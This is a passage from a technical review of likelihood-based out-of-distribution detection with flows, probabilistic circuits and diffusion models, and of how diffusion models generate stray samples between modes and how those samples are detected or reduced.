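The noise test is best in every row, though faces remain hard for the CIFAR-10 model. Density of states does much worse here than in the experiments with Glow, possibly because of the different model, the preparation of the images, or both. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the faces to the size of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They cite another detector whose AUROC on these two datasets was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the small images, which blurs them, but 0.502 when they shrank the large ones instead.

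They also tested the CIFAR-10 model on photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, snow and compression artefacts. The average AUROC was 0.85 for the noise test, 0.78 for density of states, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for the likelihood. The noise test's lowest AUROC was 0.60, on photographs with reduced contrast, where typicality and density of states both did better.

The reasoning behind the test is exact for whole distributions. A perfect flow maps genuine images as a group to Gaussian noise and maps no other distribution to it, but a single outlier can still map to ordinary-looking noise. Errors in the flow also cause false alarms. Large flat backgrounds leave visible patches in the noise, even for genuine CIFAR-10 images, so the test wrongly flags some of those images. A perfect flow would not usually leave such patches for genuine images.

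### Many likelihoods from one model

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a different type of model, the probabilistic circuit, which builds a distribution over many variables from sums and products of simpler ones. Each node is itself a distribution over some of the variables. Their test averages the likelihood at many nodes over a batch of inputs and measures how far these averages are from those the circuit predicts. It can detect a change in a few variables that leaves the overall likelihood the same. The circuit's structure also allows the predicted averages and their random variation to be calculated exactly, so the test needs no held-out data to set its threshold.

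On five tabular datasets, with one class as the genuine data and the others as outliers, the test flagged 72% of batches of ten outliers at a target false-alarm rate of 5%. Overall likelihood flagged 28%, typicality 35% and a general method for comparing two samples 68%. The comparison somewhat favours the new test, because each of the other methods had a reference sample only as large as the batch. With single records, the test flagged 4%, which is no better than chance.

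The threshold is correct only if q equals p, so as batches grow, the test begins to detect the circuit's errors. It flagged 18% of batches of 1,000 genuine records from the tables, compared with 43% to 81% for the other methods. For handwritten digits at full resolution, which the circuit models less accurately, it flagged 82% of genuine batches of that size.

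## Flow detectors with richer base distributions

Most detectors in the previous section keep the fitted density and change the score, but one can also try to improve the density. A flow that starts from a single Gaussian leaves some probability between separate clusters, and a base distribution with several modes can remove much of it. That should help a likelihood threshold reject inputs from the gaps, but it improves detection in practice only if outliers tend to fall there.

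### One mode per class

*Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models …* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) compares base distributions with one mode and with several. In its simplest experiment, the data form two Gaussian clusters in the plane, 7 apart, and the outliers are deliberately placed near the midpoint between them. A small flow with a single Gaussian as its base gave the data an average log-likelihood of −3.25 nats and the outliers −4.87. With two Gaussians in the base, the outliers' average fell to −40.11.

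The true distribution has a formula here, so its log-density can be computed exactly. The exact average is −3.18 for the data, so the single-Gaussian flow fits them almost perfectly. For the outliers it is about −13.6, so the same flow overestimates their density by a factor of roughly 6,000. Under this flow, about 7% of the data have a lower density than a typical outlier. The AUROC would therefore be about 0.93, but a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would miss the typical outlier. The two-Gaussian flow is wrong by a factor of more than 10¹¹, but it underestimates the density, which does not harm detection in a region that contains no data.

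In ten dimensions, the single-Gaussian flow even assigned a higher density to the outliers than to the data. This is partly because of the gap and partly because the outliers sit at the centre of the eight extra coordinates, which gives them an advantage of about 4 nats over the data even under the exact density.

Kamoi and Kobayashi trained image models on the trousers and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST and used handwritten digits as the outliers. The two Gaussians in the base distribution were 100 standard deviations apart for Glow and 150 for a variational autoencoder, and each training image's label determined which Gaussian it belonged to. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood of the digits, so higher is better for detection.

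| Base | Training images | Autoencoder | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | Trousers and sneakers | 1,648 | 1,372 |
| One Gaussian | Trousers only | 1,977 | 1,792 |
| One Gaussian | Sneakers only | 1,578 | 1,595 |
| Two Gaussians | Trousers and sneakers | 2,822 | 2,680 |

A model trained only on sneakers has no gap between sneakers and trousers to fill, yet it still assigns the digits a far higher likelihood than the model with two Gaussians does. Removing probability mass from the gap can therefore explain only a small part of the improvement.

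I expect more of it to come from the two distant Gaussians, which require the flow to learn what distinguishes trousers from sneakers, when a digit belongs to neither class.

In the latent space, a point halfway between Glow's two Gaussians is 50 standard deviations from each, which lowers its log-density by 50²/2 = 1,250 nats. The log-likelihood of the digits fell by 1,308, about as much as expected if they landed near the halfway point, assuming the published figures are in nats.

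The method worked less well on harder data. For CIFAR-10, Kamoi and Kobayashi had to restrict training to one tight cluster of aeroplane images and one of deer images, and even then the method made little difference to Glow's scores for images of house numbers.

### Blends of two images

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, tested inputs between classes more directly. They trained versions of Glow whose base has one Gaussian per class, then scored blends of two images from different classes. Every blend stayed above the detection threshold for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs of handwritten digits. For 1,179 pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs, all the blends passed, even though the threshold rejected 21% of genuine test photographs. On average, the models gave these blends slightly higher likelihoods than the photographs.

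A base with several modes therefore doesn't guarantee low density between classes. Training for likelihood does little to separate the classes, because knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to reduces the negative log-likelihood by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, out of thousands. Even a flow that classifies well needs only a small dip in density between classes. It assigns 99.999% probability to one class out of ten when that class's log-likelihood is about 14 nats higher than each of the others. Fetaya and colleagues confirmed this by pasting handwritten digits onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The flow still classified 98% of the images correctly, but its likelihood no longer dropped for blends.

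Blending also lowers contrast, so the test partly measures the bias towards simple images. The outcome also depends on the model. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) reports that a diffusion model gave blends of CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than the originals, whereas Guth and colleagues' network usually gave blends of ImageNet photographs higher likelihoods than the originals.

### A flow on the outputs of an object detector

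In *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning*, Feng, Lee and colleagues (2023) fitted a flow to the logits of an object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them. Logits are the numbers, one per class, that the network computes for each box and then converts into probabilities. The flow learns the density of the logits of known objects, and a low density marks an object as unknown.

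The base extends the accept/reject resampling described earlier by giving each class y its own acceptance probability a(z|y). Its density is

b(z|y) = (1 − α) g(z) a(z|y) / Z_y + α g(z),

where g is a Gaussian, Z_y is the average acceptance probability for the class, and α is the chance that the sampler runs out of attempts and accepts its last draw regardless. A class can have several modes of its own, which a base with one Gaussian per class does not allow. On a toy target of eight Gaussians split between two classes, the resampled base lowered the KL divergence of a Real NVP from 2.34 to 1.67 nats.

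The training objective takes its name, the information bottleneck, from the idea that a representation should keep what matters for the label and discard the rest. In practice, training minimizes

E[ −log q(u + ε) ] − β E[ log q(y | u + ε) ],

where u is the vector of logits and ε is a little Gaussian noise. The first term is ordinary maximum likelihood. The second rewards the flow for identifying the correct class, which the likelihood alone barely does. In the main experiments β was 30, so the class term carried about 97% of the total weight. The detection score ignores the label. It is the log-likelihood of the logits, with the base density summed over all classes.

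For the main tests, Feng and colleagues used object detectors that other researchers had trained, one on 15 of the 20 classes in Pascal VOC and one on 50 of the 80 in MS-COCO, two standard collections of labelled photographs. The outliers were objects from the remaining classes that the detector had mistaken for known ones. The table shows the true positive rate (the percentage of known objects that the system accepts) at false positive rates (the percentage of unknown objects that it accepts) of 5%, 10% and 20%.

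| Method | VOC AUROC | COCO AUROC | VOC true positives | COCO true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability, no flow | 0.901 | 0.882 | 60.1 / 72.8 / 83.1 | 61.3 / 70.6 / 78.1 |
| GMMDet, no flow | 0.931 | 0.924 | 70.7 / 80.5 / 89.3 | 69.5 / 80.2 / 87.9 |
| Gaussian base | 0.915 | 0.924 | 72.2 / 77.8 / 86.1 | 68.2 / 81.2 / 89.4 |
| Mixture base | 0.919 | 0.925 | 69.0 / 77.0 / 86.5 | 68.3 / 80.5 / 89.6 |
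| Resampled base | 0.924 | 0.925 | 72.8 / 79.3 / 87.1 | 68.6 / 81.3 / 89.5 |
| Mixture, labels | 0.923 | 0.930 | 69.2 / 78.2 / 88.5 | 68.5 / 82.2 / 89.7 |
| Resampled, labels | 0.919 | 0.924 | 72.5 / 78.8 / 86.8 | 68.3 / 81.1 / 89.3 |
| Mixture, labels, bottleneck | 0.934 | 0.924 | 73.1 / 79.6 / 87.8 | 71.1 / 79.6 / 88.6 |
| Resampled, labels, bottleneck | 0.946 | 0.934 | 78.5 / 84.0 / 90.8 | 73.3 / 84.3 / 91.3 |

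The full method scores best in every column, but the base contributes little by itself. Replacing the Gaussian with the resampled base raises the AUROC by 0.009 on VOC and 0.001 on COCO, and adding class labels to the resampled base lowers it slightly on both. Switching to the bottleneck objective then raises the AUROC by 0.027 on VOC and 0.010 on COCO, and the true positive rate at 5% false positives by 6 and 5 percentage points. The choice of base matters more with this objective, where the resampled base beats the mixture by 0.012 on VOC and 0.010 on COCO.

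Further ablations on VOC also suggest that the class term improves detection. With moderate noise, raising β from 1 to 30 increased the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.951. Reducing the noise from a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.1 lowered it to 0.944, although less noise should leave the gaps between clusters emptier. Very strong noise ruined the detector. The number of sampler attempts had almost no effect.

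In a trial on a flying inspection robot, Feng and colleagues used a different object detector, YOLOv7, trained on computer-rendered images of a valve and a crawler robot. They tested whether the flow could flag real objects that YOLOv7 mistook for these two. The flow kept more true positives than the other methods at low false positive rates and added little to the running time or memory use on the robot's computer. All methods did worse than on VOC and COCO. Because the training images were rendered and the outliers were photographed, a flow could have succeeded partly by telling renderings from photographs, which would not help a robot recognize a real valve.

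### Defects in fifteen products

The base seems to matter more in factory inspection. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Gaussian Mixture Normalizing Flow Modeling for Unified Anomaly Detection*, trained one flow on image features of 15 kinds of product and used it to find defects. With a single Gaussian as the base, the AUROC was 0.890. Using one fixed Gaussian per product raised it to 0.931, and learning the Gaussians' positions and weights raised it to 0.945. Adding a loss that pushes the products apart raised it to 0.963, and using several Gaussians within each product raised it to 0.977. Giving that loss more weight raised it to 0.984.

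The first of these steps changes two things at once, because every flow except the one with a single Gaussian uses the product labels. The final score also uses the test image's label, so it can compare a screw only with other screws.

Yao and colleagues argue that a defect that lands between two products will have low density, but they do not measure how many defects land there. Feng and colleagues do not report where their unknown objects lie either. Of the tests described here, only those on toy clusters and blended images deliberately place inputs between modes. One could run such a test on learned features by scoring the midpoints between feature vectors from different classes.

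### A plain Gaussian base on learned features

In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) kept a single Gaussian base and trained the flow without labels. They fitted a Glow to the features that an image classifier computes just before its final layer. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the outliers, the AUROC was 0.961, compared with about 0.06 for flows on pixels. No change of base in this section improved the AUROC nearly as much, although Feng and colleagues' flows, which already worked on learned outputs, had much less room to improve. The method still depends on labels indirectly, because the classifier needed them to learn its features.

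The next table shows the AUROC for two classifiers trained on ImageNet. ReAct, a competing method, caps a classifier's largest feature values before computing a confidence score.

| Outliers | Flow, ResNet50 | ReAct, ResNet50 | Flow, Swin-T | ReAct, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.982 | 0.904 | 0.929 | 0.855 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.818 | 0.964 | 0.922 | 0.900 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.786 | 0.944 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
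| Places (scenes) | 0.725 | 0.919 | 0.770 | 0.793 |

The flow reached 0.982 on textures after a single pass through the training data, but with the same classifier it was far behind ReAct on the other three datasets.

Longer training made the detector worse. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC fell from 0.961 after the first epoch to 0.844 after a thousand, while the likelihood of the outliers kept rising. The decline began long before the flow started to overfit by the usual measure, so checking held-out data would not have revealed it. Cook and colleagues used one epoch throughout, but they also found that the best number of epochs depends on the outliers, which an operator does not have in advance.

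Rescaling every feature vector to length one helped greatly in most cases. It raised the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.982 on textures with ResNet50 and from 0.577 to 0.859 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Cook and colleagues' explanation is that length reflects the classifier's confidence, so an exceptionally clear picture of a cat can look like an outlier. However, vectors of length one lie on a sphere, which has no volume, so a flow can raise its likelihood without limit by concentrating its density on the sphere. The outliers lie on the same sphere, which may be one reason their likelihood rose with further training.

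The choice of classifier mattered more than the type of flow. Across 80 ImageNet classifiers, the AUROC on textures correlated (0.72) with how tightly the features of each class clustered. Outliers falling between the clusters could explain this, but Cook and colleagues did not check where the outliers fell.

### Diffusion models on features

Newer detectors still use learned features, and most have not changed the base distribution. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a Real NVP on rescaled classifier features, much like Cook and colleagues' method. In 2026, Kim and Yoon still describe a standard Gaussian as the typical base. Other detectors replace the flow with a diffusion model, which also starts from a single Gaussian.

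Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model's likelihoods on image features to detect outliers in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. With ImageNet as the training data and features from a vision transformer, the average AUROC over four sets of outliers was 0.952 without labels, compared with 0.929 for the best other method, and 0.964 with labels, compared with 0.962. On features from convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier, the diffusion model did worse than simpler methods, such as measuring the distance to the nearest training examples.

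The choice of features again made the largest difference. The same method scored 0.638 with features from MAE and 0.932 with features from DINOv2, both networks trained without labels. Ding and colleagues also found that models that fit the features better detected outliers better, the opposite of what Cook and colleagues saw. The two teams used different features, models and outliers, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

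In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) report an AUROC of 0.869 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, only 0.01 above Cook and colleagues' flow. With the two datasets swapped, the AUROC was 0.731.

*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes running diffusion models on the features of several networks, because each network is sensitive to different kinds of outlier. The detector uses the lowest score, which is the most suspicious. The lowest of many scores will often be low by chance, so the detector sets its threshold on held-out genuine images.

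## Diffusion models that generate samples between modes

Like a flow, a diffusion model turns Gaussian noise into data, so it can also leave samples in the gap between two clusters. It does this in many small steps, each following the score function, the gradient of the log-density. The number of samples in the gap depends largely on how well the network has learned the score there.

### From noise to a sample

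In the simplest version, training adds Gaussian noise of variance t to the data, for many values of t, and the network learns the score of the noisy data at each noise level. The score at a noisy input x is

score = (x̂ − x) / t,

where x̂ is the average of the clean inputs that could have produced x, weighted by how likely each one is. The score therefore points from the noisy input towards the best guess at the clean one.

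The sampler starts from pure noise at a large t and lowers t in small steps of size Δ. At each step, a deterministic sampler such as DDIM moves x by ½Δ times the score, while a random sampler such as DDPM moves x by Δ times the score and adds fresh Gaussian noise of variance Δ. Both also rescale x, which makes no difference here. If the score is exact and the steps are tiny, both produce samples from the data distribution p.

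### The score between two clusters

Take two equal Gaussians centred at −a and a, each with standard deviation s. Their density is proportional to

exp(−(x − a)²/2s²) + exp(−(x + a)²/2s²) = 2 exp(−(x² + a²)/2s²) cosh(ax/s²).

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives the score:

(−x + a tanh(ax/s²)) / s².

The tanh term is close to 1 on the right and −1 on the left, so the score points towards the nearer centre. The switch from one centre to the other happens within about s²/a on either side of the midpoint. For a = 0.5 and s = 0.05, that distance is 0.005, or 0.5% of the distance between the centres. The score rises from about −193 at x = −0.015 to 193 at x = 0.015. Its slope is 39,600 at the midpoint, compared with −400 at the centre of a cluster.

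Adding noise of variance t replaces s² with s² + t, which makes the step gentler. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the two clusters have merged into a single hump and the step has disappeared. The network has to represent a sharp step only near the end of generation, when little noise is left.

When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the midpoint between the two clusters is seven standard deviations from both noisy clusters, so the network gets practically no training examples there. It can learn almost any curve across the gap without affecting its training loss, and networks tend to learn smooth ones.

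### How a smoothed score strands samples

*On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) studies how a smooth score affects the samples when the training data are just two points, at −1 and 1. Small networks with a penalty on large weights learned a score made of three nearly straight pieces. It was correct near each training point and followed a gently sloping line between the two. Chen proves that a score of this shape is close to the smoothest one that keeps the training error below a small limit.

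Suppose the learned score is correct up to κ noise standard deviations from each point, that is, up to a distance of κ√t. A deterministic sampler then has an exact solution. A sample at x with |x| below 1 − κ√t ends at

x / (1 − κ√t),

which lies between the two points, and every other sample ends on a training point. With κ = 2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.2, a sample at 0.3 ends at 0.5. The exact score would have taken it to 1.

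The share of stranded samples follows from this. A sample is stranded if its noise has pushed it more than κ standard deviations towards the other point, which happens with probability Φ(−κ) when the noise is small. The same method gives the error in the score.

| κ | Samples that end between the points | Squared error of the score, relative to its mean square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.58% |
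| 3 | 0.13% | 0.020% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.0003% |

With κ = 2, the network gets more than 99% of the score right, but one sample in 44 still lands where there are no data. As with maximum likelihood, the training objective barely penalizes this stray probability mass.

### Experiments with known modes

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. They trained a DDPM on 50,000 points from three Gaussians centred at 1, 2 and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so neighbouring clusters are spaced as in the example above. Some of the 100 million samples they drew lay between the clusters, where there were no training points. The learned score was too smooth during roughly the last 20 of the 1,000 steps. When they replaced it with the true score, the stray samples disappeared.

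Three things reduced the number of stray samples:

- **More training data.** The number fell as the training set grew from 25,000 to 500,000 points.
- **More distance between modes.** With the third cluster at 4 instead of 3, far fewer samples landed between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2.
- **More sampling steps.** A related type of diffusion model also produced fewer stray samples with more steps, though some remained.

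In a second experiment, Aithal and colleagues used 100,000 points from 25 Gaussians on a square grid. The stray samples lay along the lines between nearest neighbours. When the grid was rotated by 45 degrees, the lines of stray samples rotated with it, and none appeared between modes at the same height, which were no longer nearest neighbours.

A theorem in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (Ashiq, Arora and colleagues, 2026) helps explain this pattern. For well-separated Gaussians, a DDIM trajectory moves onto the line segment between the two nearest modes once the noise is low enough, then stays close to it. A trajectory near the midpoint can get stuck there. Because the theorem assumes the exact score, Ashiq and colleagues dispute that smoothing is the only cause of interpolation.

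The theorem shows that a trajectory can get stuck, but not that this happens often. In the earlier example of two clusters with a = 0.5 and s = 0.05, if a sample is at 0.01 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the exact score takes it only to about 0.15, seven standard deviations short of the cluster's centre. But only about two noisy data points in a trillion are as far towards the other cluster as 0.01. With the exact score and tiny steps, DDIM and DDPM produce the same distribution, as Ashiq and colleagues note, so neither leaves a noticeable share of samples in the gap unless an error in the score or in the steps first brings them there.

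When samples land between modes during generation, the choice of sampler affects how many stay there. In 100,000 samples from the same trained network, DDIM left far more between the 25 modes than DDPM did, even when both took the same number of steps. The fresh noise in DDPM can push a sample off the midpoint between modes, and the score then moves it to one of them. Adding a few noisy steps at the end of a DDIM run also reduced the number of samples left between modes.

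### How large the leak is

In 2022, Salmona and colleagues, whose bounds on flows and similar models appeared earlier, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points from two Gaussians 20 standard deviations apart, the same spacing and amount of data as in the three-Gaussian experiment. A variational autoencoder with a network of similar size filled the gap with samples, and a generative adversarial network lost parts of the clusters. The diffusion model's histogram showed neither problem.

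The two results are compatible because the leak is small. *Understanding Hallucinations* does not state the size of the leak for the three Gaussians, but two later papers measured it in similar experiments. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (Chandran, Anumasa and Liu, 2025) counted 250 stray samples in 100,000, or 0.25%. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) found about 52 in a million, or 0.005%, with different clusters and a different cut-off. In Chen's model, such rates correspond to a score that is accurate up to roughly three or four noise standard deviations.

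A histogram of 20,000 samples would therefore contain between 1 and 50 stray samples spread across the whole gap, next to peaks of thousands. Nobody would notice them on a linear axis. Aithal and colleagues drew 100 million samples and used a logarithmic axis.

The leak was larger on two-dimensional grids, where Chandran and colleagues reported 1.6% and Bhosale and colleagues reported 1.2%. One likely reason is that each mode has more neighbours and fewer training points.

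In the one-dimensional case, a likelihood threshold would still reject the stray samples, so the leak is a problem for someone who needs clean samples but not for a detector. If 0.25% of the mass is spread evenly over the two gaps between the clusters at 1, 2 and 3, the density there is about 0.003, far below the threshold of about 0.4 that gives a 5% false-alarm rate.

Salmona and colleagues did find another error, which may involve much more mass. They made thousands of noisy copies of two handwritten digits, a 3 and a 7, and trained a diffusion model on them. The model seemed to reproduce both clusters of noisy images in the wrong proportions, without filling the gap between them. The excess lies on a mode that exists in the data, as in the example of the model that produces too many cats.

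The score formula shows why proportions are hard to learn. If the right-hand cluster has weight w instead of ½, the step moves from the midpoint to

x = −(s²/2a) log(w / (1 − w)),

and the score hardly changes anywhere else. For a = 0.5 and s = 0.05, going from equal weights to 90% and 10% moves the step by only 0.0055. At low noise, the only trace of the weights is therefore in a place the network never sees. It has to learn the proportions at higher noise levels, where the clusters overlap.

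### Repeated shapes and extra fingers

Mode interpolation attracted attention mainly as an explanation for why image generators draw hands with six fingers. To study this, Aithal and colleagues made 5,000 small black-and-white images with three columns. The first column could contain only a triangle, the second only a square and the third only a pentagon, so no image contained the same shape twice. Each shape was present with probability ½. A diffusion model trained on these images repeated a shape in about 5% of its samples.

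Averaging two such images would produce faint shapes, not two solid squares, so the interpolation cannot happen between pixel values. Aithal and colleagues argue that it happens in the network's internal representation. In a two-dimensional map of that representation, images with two squares lie between those with one square at the top and those with one at the bottom. This is weak evidence, because they made the map with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together but can distort larger distances. The network might instead generate each part of the image independently of the others.

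They then trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. Every hand in the data had five fingers, but some of the generated hands had more or fewer. A sixth finger could come from blending two poses so that one finger appears in both positions, but not from blending different finger counts.

In *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) found generated hands with two thumbs, which look like a blend of a left and a right hand, and hands with five fingers and no thumb, which do not fit between any of the dataset's four classes. Interpolation between modes therefore probably explains some of the malformed hands, but nobody has shown that it explains most of them. Later papers often take mode interpolation for granted anyway. For example, *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026)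 calls it common in diffusion models.

### Detecting stray samples by their trajectory

At every step, the sampler has an estimate x̂ of the finished sample. The estimate settles towards the end for an ordinary sample but keeps changing for a sample between modes, because the score changes sharply there and a small movement of x can shift the estimate a long way. Aithal and colleagues therefore compute the variance of x̂ over a chosen range of steps and discard samples whose variance is too high.

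| Data | Stray samples removed | Other samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three Gaussians | 95% | 98% |
| 25 Gaussians | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

At these rates, the test removes more good samples than stray ones when stray samples are rare. If 250 of 100,000 samples are stray, it removes about 238 of them along with 1,995 good ones. This loss matters little when samples take little compute to generate. Among the labelled hands, 40 were malformed and 88 were normal. The test would leave about 8 malformed and 71 normal ones, reducing the share of malformed hands from 31% to 10%.

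The test also needs a suitable range of steps, which differs between datasets. The range is the last 20 steps or fewer for the Gaussians, but much earlier for the shapes, while the image is still forming.

Other teams disagree about how well the test works on hands. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan et al., 2026) applied it to 128 generated hands and found it highly effective after choosing the best range of steps. Triaridis and colleagues also searched for good settings, but discarding the 10% of images with the highest variance removed only 9% (± 6 percentage points) of the malformed hands, about as many as discarding images at random would. They used DDIM with only 25 steps, which may be too few for a stable estimate, though Sobieski's team also used a deterministic sampler, with 40 steps.

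Sobieski and colleagues got better results with the local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which an image can plausibly change. Malformed hands had a higher dimension than normal ones, as if the model could vary the number of fingers. In the likelihood paradox, by contrast, an unusually low dimension identified the outliers. The result also means that the variance test's success does not prove that malformed hands lie between modes, since other kinds of instability could make the estimate fluctuate too.

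### Smoothing that produces useful samples

Because a network learns only from a finite training set, learning the exact score would make it reproduce training examples, which is a worse problem than generating samples between modes. A diffusion model generates new images only because its network does not fit that score perfectly. Chen therefore treats the smoothing as a source of creativity.

Smoothing the score is useful because of the direction in which it spreads the samples. When the training points lie on a line in a higher-dimensional space, a smoothed score fills the spaces between them but still removes all the noise at right angles to the line. Stopping the exact sampler early would instead blur the training points in every direction, as kernel density estimation does. In Chen's experiments, training points on a circle led to samples along the sides of a polygon with those points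 as its corners. The polygon comes closer to the circle as the number of points grows. Networks trained on curved surfaces in up to 20 dimensions also generated samples that followed the surface.

The same mechanism therefore fills both the gaps between training points within a cluster, where p has mass, and the gaps between clusters, where it has none. In the training set, these gaps differ only in size. Triaridis and colleagues similarly note that blending two skin tones gives a realistic new hand, but blending two finger positions may not.

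### Sharpening the score

Most repairs try to restore the sharp step in the score. Chandran and colleagues do this during sampling by subtracting a small multiple of the score's second derivative from the score. To the right of the midpoint the second derivative is negative, so the subtraction strengthens the pull to the right. On the left it is positive, so the subtraction strengthens the pull to the left. For images they estimate the second derivatives from random perturbations, which takes several extra runs of the network at each sampling step they correct.

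Bhosale and colleagues change the training instead. Their method, variance-guided score modulation, adds a penalty when the score changes too slowly from one input to the next. They justify it with a lower bound on the model's density at a distance δ from the data,

q(x) ≥ C exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2),

where C is the lowest density at the edge of the data region, S is the largest size of the score and L is its Lipschitz constant. The bound holds because the log-density cannot fall faster than its slope allows. It is too loose to predict how much mass leaks, however. For the exact density of the two clusters with a = 0.5 and s = 0.05, it says that the density at the midpoint is at least about e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ times the peak, when the true factor is about e⁻⁴⁹.

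| Repair | Data | Stray before | Stray after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian sharpening | Three Gaussians | 0.25% | 0.028% |
| Laplacian sharpening | Grid in the plane | 1.6% | 0.37% |
| Laplacian sharpening | Shapes | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| Score modulation | Three Gaussians | 0.0052% | 0.0027% |
| Score modulation | 25 Gaussians | 1.18% | 1.08% |
| Score modulation | Shapes | 29.5% | 3.0% |
| Score modulation | Hands | 23.3% | 5.2% |
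| Score modulation | Chessboards | 71% | 56% |

The two rows for shapes start from very different rates partly because Bhosale and colleagues also count missing and misplaced shapes as errors.

Laplacian sharpening works well on the Gaussians, but on the shapes it pushed samples out of the gap between modes without bringing them to a mode. The share of images with repeated shapes fell by 3.9 percentage points, but the share of blank images rose from 1.3% to 5.3%, and the share of good images stayed at 92%.

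Score modulation shows the opposite pattern of results. It removed only about a tenth of the stray samples on the grid, where interpolation is certainly the problem, but about nine tenths of the errors on the shapes. It also improved general measures of image quality, so it may help the image models in ways that have little to do with gaps between modes. The result for hands is uncertain as well, because another table in the same paper gives the rate as 11.0% before and 5.0% after. Latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed version of the image, improved less, from 19.7% to 16.5% on hands.

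### Choosing a mode at every step

With dynamic guidance, the method of Triaridis and colleagues, the network does not have to learn a sharp jump. At each sampling step, a classifier predicts which class the unfinished image most resembles, and the sampler pushes the image towards that class. With two Gaussians, the score of each cluster alone is a straight line, which is easy to learn; for the right-hand cluster it is (a − x)/s². The jump comes from the classifier switching between the two lines. Because the predicted class can change from step to step, the sampler does not have to force an image towards a class that does not suit its initial noise.

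The method removed 74% and 73% of the errors on two datasets of shapes and 45% on hands. Pushing samples towards a class fixed in advance removed 11% of the errors on the first shapes dataset and 18% on hands, but slightly increased them on the second shapes dataset. The team also adapted the method to Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older text-to-image model, using a vision-language model to pick a more specific prompt during generation. Eighteen participants judged 45.3% of the resulting images to be flawed, compared with 52.7% without the method.

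Dynamic guidance needs classes chosen so that the unwanted samples are blends of them, and it favours classes that the classifier recognizes easily. On ImageNet, it raised precision (the share of generated images that fall within the estimated support of the data) from 0.53 to 0.77, but lowered recall (the share of real images that the model covers) from 0.61 to 0.52.

Bhosale and colleagues go further and attribute mode collapse to dynamic guidance. They cite a recall of 0.23 for it, by a different measure, compared with 0.51 for their own method. But the model to which Triaridis's team applied dynamic guidance had a recall of only 0.26 without it by the same measure, so most of the difference comes from the underlying models.

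## Guidance that removes outlying samples

Dynamic guidance belongs to a family of methods that change the score at each sampling step so that fewer samples end up far from the data. Most text-to-image systems use such methods. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) investigates why these methods improve images and presents one that seems to lose less variety.

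### Why an unguided model spreads too widely

Karras and colleagues used a two-dimensional test distribution that looks like two thin trees, one for each class. Each tree consists of 1,016 narrow Gaussians that form a trunk and six generations of ever smaller branches. The score of such a mixture can be computed exactly, so they could train a small diffusion model on the exact score at as many points as they liked. The model still produced many samples well outside the branches, and a shortage of data can't explain these errors.

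Karras and colleagues attribute outlying samples to the training objective together with the network's limited capacity. The objective heavily penalizes a model for leaving out part of the data, so a network that cannot reproduce the fine detail fits a distribution that is too wide in order to cover all the data. For maximum likelihood, this follows from the forward KL divergence. Diffusion models instead learn by score matching, which minimizes the squared error of the score. Karras and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and their explanation for diffusion models is an argument by analogy with maximum likelihood.

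The analogy is reasonable. Maximum likelihood and score matching have the same optimum for a single Gaussian, so score matching would also fit one broad Gaussian to the clusters at −1 and 1 and put half of its samples in the gap. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) also point out, in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, that training many diffusion models implicitly maximizes a weighted lower bound on the likelihood. Neither fact proves that a large image model errs in the same way, but on the toy trees, plots of the learned densities show that the weaker network's density is more spread out than the stronger one's.

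### How a worse model pulls samples inward

Guidance uses two models, a better one with density q₁ and a worse one with density q₀. At every step each model estimates the finished sample, and the sampler combines the estimates D₁ and D₀ into

D = D₁ + (w − 1)(D₁ − D₀).

With a weight w of 1 there is no guidance. With a larger weight, the sampler goes past the better model's estimate, away from the worse one's. In terms of scores, it follows

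∇ log q₁(x) + (w − 1) ∇ log( q₁(x) / q₀(x) ),

where both densities are those at the current noise level. The second term pushes the sample towards places where the ratio of the better density to the worse one is higher. If q₀ is a more spread-out version of q₁, the ratio falls with distance from the data, so the push is inward.

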